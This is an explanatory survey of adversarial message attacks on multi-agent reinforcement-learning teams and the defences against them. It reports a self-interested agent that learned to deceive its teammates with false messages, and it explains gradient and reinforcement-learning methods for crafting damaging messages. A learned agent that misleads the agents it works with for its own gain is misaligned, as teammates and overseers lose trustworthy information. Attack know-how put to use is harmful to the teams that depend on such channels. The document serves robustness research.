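# Adversarial message attacks on communicating multi-agent reinforcement learning agents

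## How agents learn to send messages, and where an attacker can interfere

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, such as robots or units in a game, to do a task together through trial and error, using rewards. Each agent usually sees only part of the situation, so designers often give the team a communication channel and let the agents learn what messages to send while they learn the task. After training, each agent acts partly on the messages it receives from the others.

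An adversarial message attack exploits an agent's reliance on messages from other agents. The attacker changes the messages an agent receives, and the agent makes a worse decision even though its own software still works as before. Researchers have tried such attacks on grid games, StarCraft battles, robot teams, and cars that share what their sensors pick up. The networks in the car studies mostly learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) rather than from reward, but there too the attacker alters a learned message before the receiver uses it.

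A *message* is a vector or symbol that one agent sends to another at a time step and that the receiver's policy takes as input. The *victim* is the agent whose incoming messages the attacker corrupts.

### Policies, rewards and messages

At each time step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Its *policy* is the rule, today a neural network, that turns what it has observed into an action or into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, $R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *Q-value* of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, $Q^\pi(s,u) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, u_t = u]$ for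 action $u$ in state $s$. Many of the agents in this literature take the action with the highest estimated Q-value. To change what such an agent does, an attacker needs to distort the estimates only enough for a different action to rank highest.

The state $s$ is the whole situation. Under *partial observability*, no agent sees the full state. Each agent gets a private observation and keeps a history $\tau$ of what it has seen and done. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and none sees everything. They also distinguish environment actions, which change the world, from communication actions, which other agents observe but which do not directly affect the world or the reward.

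The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with communication (Dec-POMDP-Com). *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) defines it for two agents. The model has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a function giving the probability of the next state, a reward shared by the team, a set of observations for each agent with their probabilities, and a time horizon. Communication adds an alphabet of messages and a cost for sending each one, with a null message that has zero cost. In each cycle, the agents act, observe, and then send messages, which arrive immediately.

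Each agent therefore has two policies. In the notation of Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, a study of message attacks, agent $i$ has

$$p_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in}) \quad \text{and} \quad v_i(m_i^{out} \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in}),$$

an action policy and a message policy, both of which take the agent's history and its incoming message as input. A communication protocol turns everyone's outgoing messages into the incoming message for each agent. The formalism is still current: *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) conditions each policy on the agent's history and the others' messages in the same way, and *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) treats a broadcast message as one more observation for everyone else.

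Apart from any penalty for sending messages, the team's reward depends only on the state and the agents' actions. A false message can therefore do damage only by changing a receiver's action. If the receiver would have acted the same way anyway, the attack has no effect at that step, though a recurrent network may carry the false message forward in its memory.

The agents in most of these teams learn together, often in a simulator where the training algorithm has access to all the information. They then run separately, each using only its own history and the messages it receives. In ordinary training, all the agents pursue the same reward and nobody tampers with the channel, so the receiver's network is never trained on messages designed to mislead it and has no incentive to treat messages with caution.

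### How the main systems produce and combine messages

Foerster and colleagues proposed one of the earliest deep-learning methods, Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), which treats the choice of a message as a second action. The network produces one set of Q-values for environment actions and another for a small set of discrete symbols, and the agent picks the highest-valued option from each. Learning starts slowly because a useful message brings no reward until the receiver has learned to act on it. Their second method, DIAL, avoids this problem by passing real-valued messages during training, so that the receiver's error can flow back through the channel and correct the sender directly. At run time, DIAL converts the messages to bits.

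CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced in the same month, keeps the messages continuous. Each of $J$ agents holds a hidden vector $h_j$, the network's internal summary of what that agent knows, and receives the average of everybody else's:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}.$$

A further layer combines $h_j$ and $c_j$ into a new hidden vector, and the exchange can repeat before the agents act. Averaging dilutes a false message. In a team of ten, a change to one agent's vector moves the average by a ninth of that change. An attacker who is free to send larger numbers can offset this dilution. After the first exchange, the honest agents' own vectors also contain some of the false information, so further exchanges spread it.

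TarMAC replaces the plain average with a weighted one. As Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, describe it, each message has two parts, a signature $k_i$ that encodes whom the message is for and a value $v_i$ that carries the content. The receiver computes a query $q_j$ from its own state and weights each message by how well signature and query match:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i,$$

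where $d_k$ is the length of the signature and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. This lets a car at a junction attend to the one vehicle that matters. It also means that the sender writes its own claim to attention. An attacker who controls the whole message can try to raise $\alpha_{ji}$ through the signature and then use the value to mislead, which the fixed weights of CommNet do not allow.

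*Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces NDQ (nearly decomposable Q-functions), in which agents mostly act alone and communicate only when it helps. Agent $i$ draws its message to agent $j$ from a Gaussian distribution whose mean a network computes. Training increases the mutual information between the message and the receiver's choice of action (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) and reduces the message's entropy, roughly its information content. Useless messages drift towards zero and the system drops them. On StarCraft tasks, Wang and colleagues could drop 80% of the messages without much loss, but win rates collapsed when they dropped all of them. This helps an attacker, because the few messages that remain are the ones training has selected for influencing the receiver.

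Graph neural networks generalise these schemes. The agents are nodes, an edge joins any two that can communicate, and each node combines the messages from its neighbours. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, each agent sends one of $K$ discrete messages, receives those of agents within radio range, and feeds an attention-weighted sum of them to its policy along with its own observation. Sukhbaatar and colleagues note that CommNet with a limited range is also a graph network. If agents exchange messages over several rounds, a false message can reach agents well outside its sender's radio range.

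The agents in all these systems learn a code, though they could instead send each other their raw observations. If sharing is perfect and free, the problem becomes a single centralised one, as *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) notes, and Goldman and Zilberstein showed that exchanging observations is sufficient for optimal control. Designers use learned codes anyway because bandwidth is scarce. In the experiments in *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), a message that shares an observation is as long as the observation, while a RIAL message consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1. A long observation gives an attacker many numbers to alter, but each has a known meaning, such as the distance to the car on the left, which a receiver could in principle compare with its own sensors. A two-number code leaves an attacker little room, but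 a person or a simple check could not recognise anything in it as false.

### The benchmark tasks

Most of the attack experiments use three tasks, with small variations.

In **Predator-Prey**, agents on a grid hunt prey that move at random. Xue and colleagues use three predators, six prey and a $7 \times 7$ grid. Each predator sees the $3 \times 3$ block around it, and a catch succeeds only if at least two nearby predators attempt it at the same time. The team earns 10 for each catch, so a perfect score is 60. In the harder version, it also loses 0.5 for each failed attempt. An episode ends after 60 steps or when no prey remain. Standen and colleagues use nearly the same reward and add a version with diagonal moves and positions off the grid.

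**Traffic Junction**, from the CommNet paper, puts cars on fixed routes through a crossing. A car can only advance one cell or brake, and it sees only the cells next to it, but it can exchange messages with every other car. Each collision carries a penalty of 10. To discourage braking forever, each car also adds $0.01\tau$ to the team's penalty at every step, where $\tau$ here is the number of steps since the car arrived. A car that sits still for a whole 40-step episode adds about 8, slightly less than one collision. The original task has a $14 \times 14$ grid and at most ten cars; the attack studies use versions ranging from one junction with five cars to four junctions with twenty.

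On this task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that cars using the simplest type of network had at least one collision in about 21% of episodes without communication (with wide variation between runs) and in 2% with CommNet. The score of agents trained and run without messages is the *no-communication baseline*, the natural reference point for measuring an attack. An attack that lowers a team's score to this baseline has removed the benefit of communication, and one that lowers it further has made the messages harmful.

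The **StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge** (SMAC) is the most elaborate of the three. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues built it from small battles in the video game StarCraft II (*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, 2019). Each unit on one side is controlled by its own learning agent, and the game's scripted opponent controls the other side. A unit sees enemies within a range of 9, shoots within a range of 6, and can move, attack, stop or do nothing. The main measure is the share of battles won. Agents train on a more detailed reward, which *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the damage done to enemies plus 10 for each kill and 200 for a win.

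Standard SMAC is a poor test of communication. Its rules forbid agents to use one another's observations at test time, and *SMACv2* (2022), its revision, criticises the original for lacking meaningful partial observability. To test communication better, Wang and colleagues cut the sight range from 9 to 2 and added maps that reward it. On one map, three Banelings (units that explode on contact) must strike an enemy together, before a medical unit can heal it. On another, a scout finds four enemies at a random spot, and two fighters elsewhere must go and kill them. Only the scout knows where the enemies are, so winning depends on a single sender. Xue and colleagues run their StarCraft attacks on these two maps and on slightly larger versions of them. Their results therefore come from maps where agents depend on messages to win, which favours an attacker.

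### The attacker's options

A *message-only attack* changes the messages agents receive without changing the physical behaviour of the attacker or sender. In an *action attack*, a team member takes harmful actions in the environment. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* that message attacks are stealthier, because an agent that acts badly earns less reward and draws attention, while one that only sends bad messages still behaves normally. Xue and colleagues use a message-only set-up, in which the corrupted agent keeps its original action and message policies and only adds something to its outgoing message.

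In message-only attacks, much depends on the attacker's position. A *malicious sender* is a team member, corrupted or with its own goals, that sends harmful messages under its own identity. A *man-in-the-middle* is an outsider who intercepts messages and changes them before delivery. Either may alter a genuine message or inject a new one, and Standen and colleagues treat alteration and injection as separate families of attack. Either may also target a single victim or change a broadcast that the whole team receives. Targeting a single victim affects less traffic and is harder to notice, but the attack can do damage only through that agent.

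Studies differ most over how much an attacker may change a message. Some follow work on image classifiers: the attacker adds a *perturbation* to the genuine message, and its size is limited, for instance to a distance $\epsilon$. Sun and colleagues object that many realistic attacks are not small in this sense. Swapping a word in a sentence or shifting a signal by a few bits changes the numbers a lot and may still look normal. They instead let the attacker rewrite messages at will, but only fewer than half of the $N-1$ messages that the victim receives, which means at most three of eight in a team of nine.

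Attacks also differ in whether the attacker knows the victim's network (*white-box*) or not (*black-box*). Xue and colleagues assume a black-box attacker and call white-box access too idealistic, while Standen and colleagues assume full white-box access to explore the worst case. The black-box assumption looks doubtful for a malicious sender in particular. CommNet and TarMAC, like the standard SMAC agents, use one set of network weights for the whole team, so an attacker who takes over one agent and can read its memory also has a copy of the victim's network.

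Cryptography blocks some of these routes. Encryption hides the contents of a message from anyone without the key. Authentication attaches a code or signature that only a key-holder can produce, so the receiver can check who sent the message and whether it has been changed.

| Attacker's move | Encryption alone | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider reads messages | Stops it | No effect |
| Outsider alters a message in transit | Hides the contents, but with some ciphers blind changes get through | Stops it |
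| Outsider injects a message in a member's name | Prevents chosen contents, though not random ones | Stops it, given a counter or time stamp against replayed messages |
| Outsider blocks or delays a message | No effect | No effect |
| Corrupted member sends a false message | No effect | No effect |

The attack in the last row works even when messages are signed. A valid signature shows that a message came from a certain member and arrived unaltered, but not that its contents are true. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker can hack an agent and change its messages before they leave, so that the agent's own software encrypts and signs the false messages with valid keys. A man-in-the-middle result therefore applies to teams with weak or missing authentication, while a malicious-sender result applies to any team whose members an attacker can compromise.

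### Computing a harmful message

In this example with invented numbers, a car nears a junction and receives one number, $m$, from a car it cannot see. Its network assigns braking a value of 1.0 and continuing a value of $0.6 + 0.8m$. The genuine message is $m = 0.1$, so continuing scores 0.68 and the car brakes. If an attacker raises $m$ to 0.6, continuing scores 1.08, so the car continues and the resulting collision reduces the team's reward by 10.

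The decision flips at $m = 0.5$. If the attacker could change $m$ by at most 0.3, $m would reach only 0.4, driving would score 0.92, and the car would still brake. If $m$ were the average of messages from four cars, as in CommNet, an attacker who controlled one car would have to change its message by 2.0 to shift $m$ by the same 0.5. The hidden car may also send 0.6 when the road is clear, in which case no check on the range of values would catch the attack.

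How does the attacker find 0.6? With white-box access it can use the gradient, the rate at which the victim's output changes with each number in the message. In the illustration the value of driving rises by 0.8 per unit of $m$ while the value of braking stays put, so the attacker should push $m$ up. For a real network the attacker chooses a loss function $L$ that grows as the victim moves away from its original choice, and takes a step in the direction that increases it. The fast gradient method does this once, which works well if the network responds roughly linearly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats it:

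$$m \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(m + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_m L}{\lVert \nabla_m L \rVert}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the result back to the nearest point within distance $\epsilon$ of the genuine message. (DIAL trains its senders with much the same information, the derivative of the receiver's error with respect to the message. The attacker follows it the wrong way.)

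A gradient attack takes little compute, but in its basic form it only makes the victim choose a different action. Standen and colleagues stress that this may not hurt, because an agent with several good routes to its goal can switch between them without doing worse. One remedy is to first learn which actions would damage the team and then use the gradient to induce them. A black-box attacker can also train a *surrogate model*, a copy of the victim's network fitted to observed data, and take gradients from it.

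The other approach is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the team's reward. Xue and colleagues do this with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. Their attacker sees the corrupted agent's history, its incoming message and its intended outgoing message, and produces a vector to add to the outgoing message. Instead of PGD's hard limit, they use a penalty on the squared distance between the genuine message and the altered one, so the attacker can make a large change if the damage to the team outweighs the penalty.

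In the junction example, such an attacker would not know the 0.8. It would try different values of $m$, find that those above 0.5 sometimes cause a crash, and send them more often. Over a long episode it can also learn things that a single gradient step does not optimise for, such as which moments are worth attacking. However, it needs time to train, and the resulting policy works only against the team and task it trained on. If the defenders change something, the attacker has to train again. An attacker that optimises against the victim or defence actually in place, whether by retraining or by another method, is an *adaptive attacker*. An attacker that learns by trial and error also needs to see the reward. A deployed team does not normally broadcast its reward, so the attacker needs a simulator of the task or some other way to measure the damage.

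## A self-interested agent that learned to send false messages

An agent can learn to send harmful messages even if nobody trains it to do harm. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooperative team with a shared communication channel, froze its networks, and replaced one member with an agent that maximises only its own reward, which does not include the other agents' losses. The replacement learned to send messages that misreport what it had seen, and the honest agents' scores fell by 32% to 69%.

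### The three tasks

All three tasks take place on grids where agents see only their surroundings and can send messages to any agent within a set distance.

In **coverage**, six agents explore a $24 \times 24$ grid, 40% of which is obstacles, and an agent earns 1 for each cell it enters that no agent has visited before. Each agent can observe which cells it has visited but not which ones its teammates have, so it depends on messages to avoid revisiting their cells. **Split coverage** adds a wall down the middle of the grid with a one-cell gap. All the agents start on the left, and only new cells on the right earn a reward. In **path planning**, sixteen agents move around a $12 \times 12$ warehouse, each towards its own goal, and earn 1 for every step they spend on it, up to 50 per episode. Two agents cannot occupy the same cell, and none can see where the others are.

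### How the agent learns what to send

Each agent encodes its view as a vector and sends it to the agents in range. A graph network then passes the vectors along over several hops:

$$X' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} S^k X H_k.$$

Here each row of $X$ is one agent's message, $S$ records which agents can reach each other, and the $H_k$ are learned weights. Row $i$ of $X'$ combines messages from agents up to $K$ hops away from agent $i$, and another network turns that row into probabilities over moves. The honest agents share one set of weights, while the self-interested agent has its own.

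An ordinary policy gradient makes an agent's own action more likely if things then went better than expected. Blumenkamp and Prorok extend this to everyone else's actions. For a self-interested agent $n$ with weights $\theta^n$, the gradient is

$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\, A^n(s)\Big],$$

where $z$ stands for all the agents' observations and the advantage $A^n(s)$ measures how much better agent $n$ did than a second network, the critic, had predicted. The sum runs over every agent $j$ in the team. Agent $n$'s weights can affect another agent's action only through the messages $n$ sends, so each of those terms measures how a small change in the messages would shift agent $j$'s choice. Suppose a neighbour turns left and leaves a corridor of unvisited cells to agent $n$, which then earns more than the critic predicted. The update alters $n$'s message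 so that the neighbour turns left more often in situations like that one.

The honest team's members learned to send useful messages by training with the same formula, except that it used every agent's advantage instead of one agent's. The formula can produce informative or false messages, depending on whose reward the training maximizes.

Whether this counts as "emergence", and how far, is debatable. No term in the gradient rewards falsehood or damage, but the gradient does tune the messages for their effect on other agents by differentiating through those agents' frozen networks. The self-interested agent is therefore a white-box attacker during training. A selfish agent that learned only from its own moves would not get such a direct signal about what to send. The self-interested agent also trains for longer than the team, with 40 million steps against 20 million in coverage and 15 million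 against 2 million in split coverage.

### Decoding the messages

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter network on 50,000 samples from honest agents to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. They then applied it to messages from both kinds of agent and scored the reconstructions by mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect match. They report scores of 0.82 for honest agents and 0.29 for the self-interested agent in coverage, 0.66 and 0.11 in split coverage, and 1.00 and 0.32 in path planning. The self-interested agent's decoded messages misrepresented where it had been in the coverage tasks and gave a false goal in path planning.

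A low score by itself could mean only that the new agent had developed its own code. But the receivers' networks had not changed, so they still processed its messages according to the old code. To measure the effect on the receivers, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another interpreter on the output of the graph network to recover each honest agent's internal estimate of which cells the whole team had covered. With the self-interested agent's messages switched on, the score of that estimate fell from 0.84 to 0.38 in one set of examples and from 0.93 to 0.42 in another. For the purposes of an attack, the messages were false because they misled the honest agents about which cells the team had covered.

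### What the false messages cost

The table gives the honest agents' average return per agent over 100 episodes. When the link is "closed", the self-interested agent is present but exchanges no messages with the others, who can still communicate among themselves. The losses are relative to the intact team.

| Task | Intact team | Intact team, messages off | Selfish agent, link closed | Selfish agent, link open | Loss, closed | Loss, open |
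|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 8.5 (13%) | 21.5 (32%) |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 38.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 5.4 (10%) | 18.1 (34%) |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 22.4 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 1.1 (4%) | 20.2 (69%) |

Opening the link raised the self-interested agent's own return from 45.5 to 103.7 in coverage (a gain of 128%), from 27.6 to 90.9 in split coverage (229%) and from 17.8 to 37.7 in path planning (112%).

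The experiment does not support treating the closed-link loss as the damage from selfish actions and the rest as the damage from messages. Opening the link changes the messages the self-interested agent receives and how its teammates move, so its own movements change too. Closing the link also removes useful information, since the honest agents no longer receive anything about where that agent has been, and it no longer learns where they have been. According to the README of proroklab's *Adversarial Comms*, the code released with the paper, the link is closed only at evaluation, so the agent is running a policy it learned with the link open. An agent trained to be selfish without messages might have taken more.

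The intact team's average of 67.1 cells per agent also seems to come from five agents rather than six. Six agents at that average would have covered 403 cells, but the coverage grid has only about 346 free cells. Five agents would also fit the README, which describes a cooperative test that disables the self-interested agent. If six agents shared the 346 cells equally, each would get 57.7, slightly less than the 58.6 that the honest agents got with the link closed. The whole apparent loss in coverage with the link closed may therefore come from an extra agent competing for the same cells.

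The false messages redistributed reward in split coverage but reduced the total in path planning. In split coverage, the five honest agents and the selfish one together collected about 265 whether the link was open or closed. The selfish agent gained cells at the honest agents' expense, but the total area covered by the end of these long episodes was about the same. In path planning, the fifteen honest agents lost 19.1 each when the link opened, about 287 in all, while the selfish agent gained 20. Most of the lost reward went to no agent, presumably because misdirected agents blocked one another.

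In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) ran a better control on the coverage task, with one self-interested agent and three honest ones. The selfish agent still pursued its own reward but passed correct messages to the team. The team then did about as well as when the selfish agent sent nothing, and Piazza and Behzadan attribute most of the loss to the false messages rather than to the agent's presence on the grid. The result supports this view, although the control still doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the selfish agent moves among teammates who are now better informed.

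In all three tasks, the honest agents scored lower with the self-interested agent's messages than the intact team did with no messages (63.2, 38.9 and 22.4). Those reference scores appear to come from the trained team with its messages switched off. A team trained without messages would probably do better, which would widen the gap. The number of agents also matters here. In split coverage, the gap is 4.1, against a standard deviation of 11.0 in the reference score, and an extra agent sharing the cells could explain it. In ordinary coverage, dividing the reference total among six agents instead of five still leaves 52.7 each, well above the honest agents' 45.6. Path planning is the clearest case, because the honest agents scored 8.9 against 22.4 and there is no common pool of cells to divide.

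### When the effect disappears

If an agent learns to send false messages only because they free up something it wants, it should not learn to send them when there is nothing to compete for. Blumenkamp and Prorok tested this by closing the gap in the wall, with the self-interested agent alone on the left and the honest agents on the right, and keeping the communication network connected. The self-interested agent learned to cover its own side, and the honest agents covered as much with its messages as without them. Misleading them would have brought it no reward, so training did not push it to send false messages.

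This condition is useful for a designer, but it applies only to agents that are indifferent to their teammates. An attacker that explicitly aims to lower the team's reward does not need a contested resource. Contention can also be as ordinary as two robots needing the same aisle, as happens in path planning.

Retraining the team also works. When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the honest agents resume training with the self-interested agent in place, their returns recovered to 60.8, 50.8 and 27.1, close to those of the intact team. The self-interested agent earned 32.9, 10.4 and 5.6, less than it had earned with the link closed. The honest agents had adapted to its movements as well as its messages, so its lower returns may not be due to the messages alone.

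But in this test the team adapted while the self-interested agent stayed fixed, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both together to future work. So the result shows that a team can learn to cope with one particular sender, given time. In the coverage task, the commands in the released code allow another 20 million steps for this learning, which is as many as the team's original training and more than a team will have when it meets a new false sender in the field.

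A designer could instead limit the dependence on messages from the start. Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, define the power of a message roughly as the drop in a receiver's expected return if the worst possible message replaced the real one. They add a penalty for this quantity to the training objective, so that training favors ways of doing the task that do not depend on a teammate's messages. This can reduce performance somewhat in an honest team, and it helps only if the task can be done in such ways.

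### Filtering messages that do not fit together

Two agents close together see overlapping parts of the world, so their messages should agree. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, use this to build a filter that needs no examples of false messages. Each agent sends a compressed description of its view and a measure of its uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how values at different positions vary together, learns from honest agents how similar two descriptions should be, given the senders' relative positions.

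The receiver then compares three explanations for each neighbour's message: it is true, it describes a plausible scene unrelated to the actual surroundings, or it describes an implausible scene. Bayes' theorem gives the probability $c_i(j)$ that neighbour $j$ is truthful, as judged by agent $i$, and the receiver multiplies $j$'s contribution by that number before adding it to the others:

$$f_i = \sigma\Big(h_0(z_i) + \sum_{j} c_i(j)\, s_{ij}\, h_1(z_j)\Big).$$

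The $z$'s are the descriptions, $h_0$ and $h_1$ are learned linear maps, $s_{ij}$ adjusts for the number of neighbours, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity. If every $c_i(j)$ is 1, this is the original network. If one of them is close to 0, that neighbour's message has almost no effect.

Mitchell and colleagues sort bad senders by what they know. A faulty one sends errors with no purpose. A "naive" one learns to manipulate the team without knowing about any filter, a "cautious" one keeps its messages within the normal range, and an "omniscient" one trains against the filter itself, which makes it an adaptive attacker. In their first test, a supervised task, six agents each see a small patch of an image and together decide whether it shows an aeroplane or a car. Without the filter, a naive sender cut the honest agents' accuracy from 75.0% to 50.2%, no better than guessing. With the filter, accuracy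 was 75.2% against the naive sender, 73.5% against the cautious one and 63.5% against the omniscient one.

The second test uses the coverage task again, with six agents trained by reinforcement learning. Mitchell and colleagues measure the share of the free area covered after 58 steps, the minimum six agents would need to cover all of it. This measure shows slowdowns that the end-of-episode totals don't show.

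| Team of six | Area covered after 58 steps |
|---|---|
| All honest, no filter | 71.9% |
| All honest, filter on | 70.4% |
| All honest, no messages | 45.9% |
| One naive selfish agent, no filter | 44.5% |
| One naive selfish agent, filter on | 64.9% |
| One omniscient selfish agent, filter on | 56.5% |

The filter reduces an honest team's coverage very little. A simpler safeguard against outliers, replacing the sum of the messages with their median, reduced it to 50.9%, which removed most of the benefit of communicating. Against the naive agent, the filter recovered most of the loss, and Mitchell and colleagues attribute the rest to that agent's own inefficient movements. The honest agents' individual coverage supports this explanation, at 11.3% of the area each compared with 11.7% in an all-honest team.

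The omniscient agent got past the filter much more often, and over the full episode it still covered more than twice as much as an average honest agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that no filter can catch every such sender without also harming honest teams, because a capable attacker can make its messages as close to honest ones as necessary. But to evade the filter, a message must fit the neighbours' reports, so it cannot stray far from the truth and does less damage.

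The method also requires agents to have overlapping views and reliable relative positions, and the filter has to allow for enough bad senders. In the image task with eight agents, three of them cautious attackers, accuracy was 70.7% when the filter allowed for three bad senders and 52.2% when it allowed for only one. The method uses information from a single moment and ignores earlier messages and the sender's actions.

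### Checking messages against behaviour

Piazza and Behzadan use the evidence that this filter leaves out. Their defence borrows the idea of theory of mind, reasoning about another agent from its point of view. Agents send their observations openly instead of in a learned code. The receiver runs the reported observation $o$ through its own network, looks at the action $a$ that the sender then took, and asks whether a cooperative agent would have done roughly the same:

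$$\max_{a'} A(o, a') - A(o, a) \le \rho,$$

where $A$ is the receiver's estimate of how good an action is and $\rho$ is a tolerance. An agent that claims to stand beside unvisited cells and then walks away from them fails the test. Each receiver starts with full trust in every teammate and raises or lowers it after each step, by an amount that depends on how often the sender has passed or failed so far. That trust is the probability of using the sender's next message.

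On the coverage task, the behavioural check did about as well as a message filter based on an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal messages). Piazza and Behzadan then let the honest team retrain with the self-interested agent present, which changed the honest agents' messages. The message filter stopped working because it had learned the old messages, while the behavioural check was unaffected. However, this was a simple filter without the Gaussian process that Mitchell and colleagues used, so the experiment does not show that the behavioural check beats their method.

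The defence distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the self-interested one. It assumes that agents can see one another's actions and that all honest agents share a policy, and it uses more bandwidth because agents send their full observations. A sender trained against the check could invent an observation that justifies the move it would have made anyway, so that its behaviour matches its message. Piazza and Behzadan kept the self-interested agent's policy fixed while the team retrained, so their results do not show how well the defence would work against an attacker that adapts to it.

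## A compromised teammate trained to send damaging messages

Xue and colleagues train a corrupted team member to lower the team's reward, whereas the self-interested agent in the previous section misled its teammates only when it had something to gain. The corrupted member acts as before but adds a learned vector to each message it sends.

They understate Blumenkamp and Prorok's attack by describing it as random noise, since that agent learned its messages through long training. Apart from the goal, the two attacks differ mainly in what the attacker needs to know. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent learned from gradients that ran through its teammates' networks, while this attacker learns from the reward alone.

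### How the attacker trains

At each step a small network turns the corrupted agent's history, its incoming message and the genuine message $m^{out}$ it is about to send into the mean of a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread. The attacker draws a vector $\delta$ from that distribution and sends $m^{adv} = m^{out} + \delta$. With the team's reward negated, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the network to maximise

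$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A)\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert m^{out} - m^{adv} \rVert^2\big].$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the probability of drawing $\delta$ under the updated network divided by its probability under the old one. If a $\delta$ did more damage than expected, the advantage $A$ is positive and the update makes that $\delta$ more likely. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5, raising the probability beyond 1.5 times its old value in one update does not increase the clipped objective any further.

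The penalty on large changes has a weight $\alpha$ of only 0.001, so it probably restrains the attacker very little. Unless the code rescales rewards, the penalty for one message matches the reward for one catch in Predator-Prey only when the squared length of $\delta$ reaches 10,000. Consistent with this, the altered messages in a StarCraft example from Xue and colleagues are quite different from the genuine ones. The attacker stays hidden mostly because it behaves normally.

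The attacker can optimize $J$ without the victims' weights, but it has to play many episodes with teammates whose networks stay fixed. In practice, this requires a simulator with the real teammates or good copies of them, which is more access than the term "black-box" suggests.

### What the attack did to three kinds of team

Xue and colleagues chose three communication methods to represent practical constraints: CommNet for delayed messages, TarMAC for local communication and NDQ for limited bandwidth. For each method, they trained a team, picked one member at random to corrupt, and trained its attack. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and report 95% confidence intervals.

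On the CommNet team in Predator-Prey, the attack cut the return by 40% when failed catches carried no penalty and by 33% when they did. At the start of training, when the attacker's network still produced random vectors, the return barely changed. The predators could therefore tolerate noise in their messages, and the damage came from what the attacker learned. With three predators, one sender supplies half of the average that each teammate receives, which favours the attacker.

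The attack could have done more damage than these percentages show. Xue and colleagues stopped training it when the team's return fell to a preset value, 23 in the first version and 20 in the second, because they needed a fixed attack to train their defence on. The intact team's return must have been about 38 and 30, respectively. In the version without penalties, that is a fall from nearly four of the six prey caught to a little over two. The figures also don't show whether the predators would have done better with no messages at all, because they compare the attacked team with the intact team, not with a team that doesn't communicate.

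For **TarMAC** in Traffic Junction, the results are success rates:

| Condition | Easy (one junction, up to 5 cars) | Hard (four junctions, up to 20 cars) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 94.9 ± 0.2% |
| Attack | 87.2 ± 4.68% | 88.75 ± 7.29% |
| Attack, with the filter described below | 96.41 ± 1.38% | 93.23 ± 8.11% |

In the easy version, failures rose from about one episode in a thousand to one in eight. The result for the hard version is inconclusive because the interval under attack, about 81.5% to 96%, includes the intact team's 94.9%. A smaller effect would be plausible there, since the corrupted car is one of up to twenty and its messages reach only some of the others, but five runs are too few to establish it with this much spread.

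**NDQ** was tested on two StarCraft maps where three units depend on one another's messages. One map has three Banelings, and the other has a scout and two fighters. Win rates fell sharply on both. In one example from the Baneling map, the false message gave a worse action the highest Q-value for one of the two honest units.

The random choice of attacker probably matters a great deal on the scout map, because a corrupted scout can send the fighters anywhere, whereas fighters have little information to share. Standen and colleagues later criticised earlier attacks for choosing arbitrarily which messages to alter, or for using teams so small that there was little choice to make.

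### A filter that detects and repairs

To defend the team, Xue and colleagues place a two-stage filter between senders and receivers. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and the filter randomly flags messages according to that probability. A second network, the reconstructor, tries to restore the original version of each flagged message. Messages that aren't flagged pass through unchanged.

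PPO trains the filter to maximise the team's return under attack. Two further terms in its objective depend on which messages were malicious and what they contained before the attacker altered them. A defender has this information only if it runs the attack itself in simulation.

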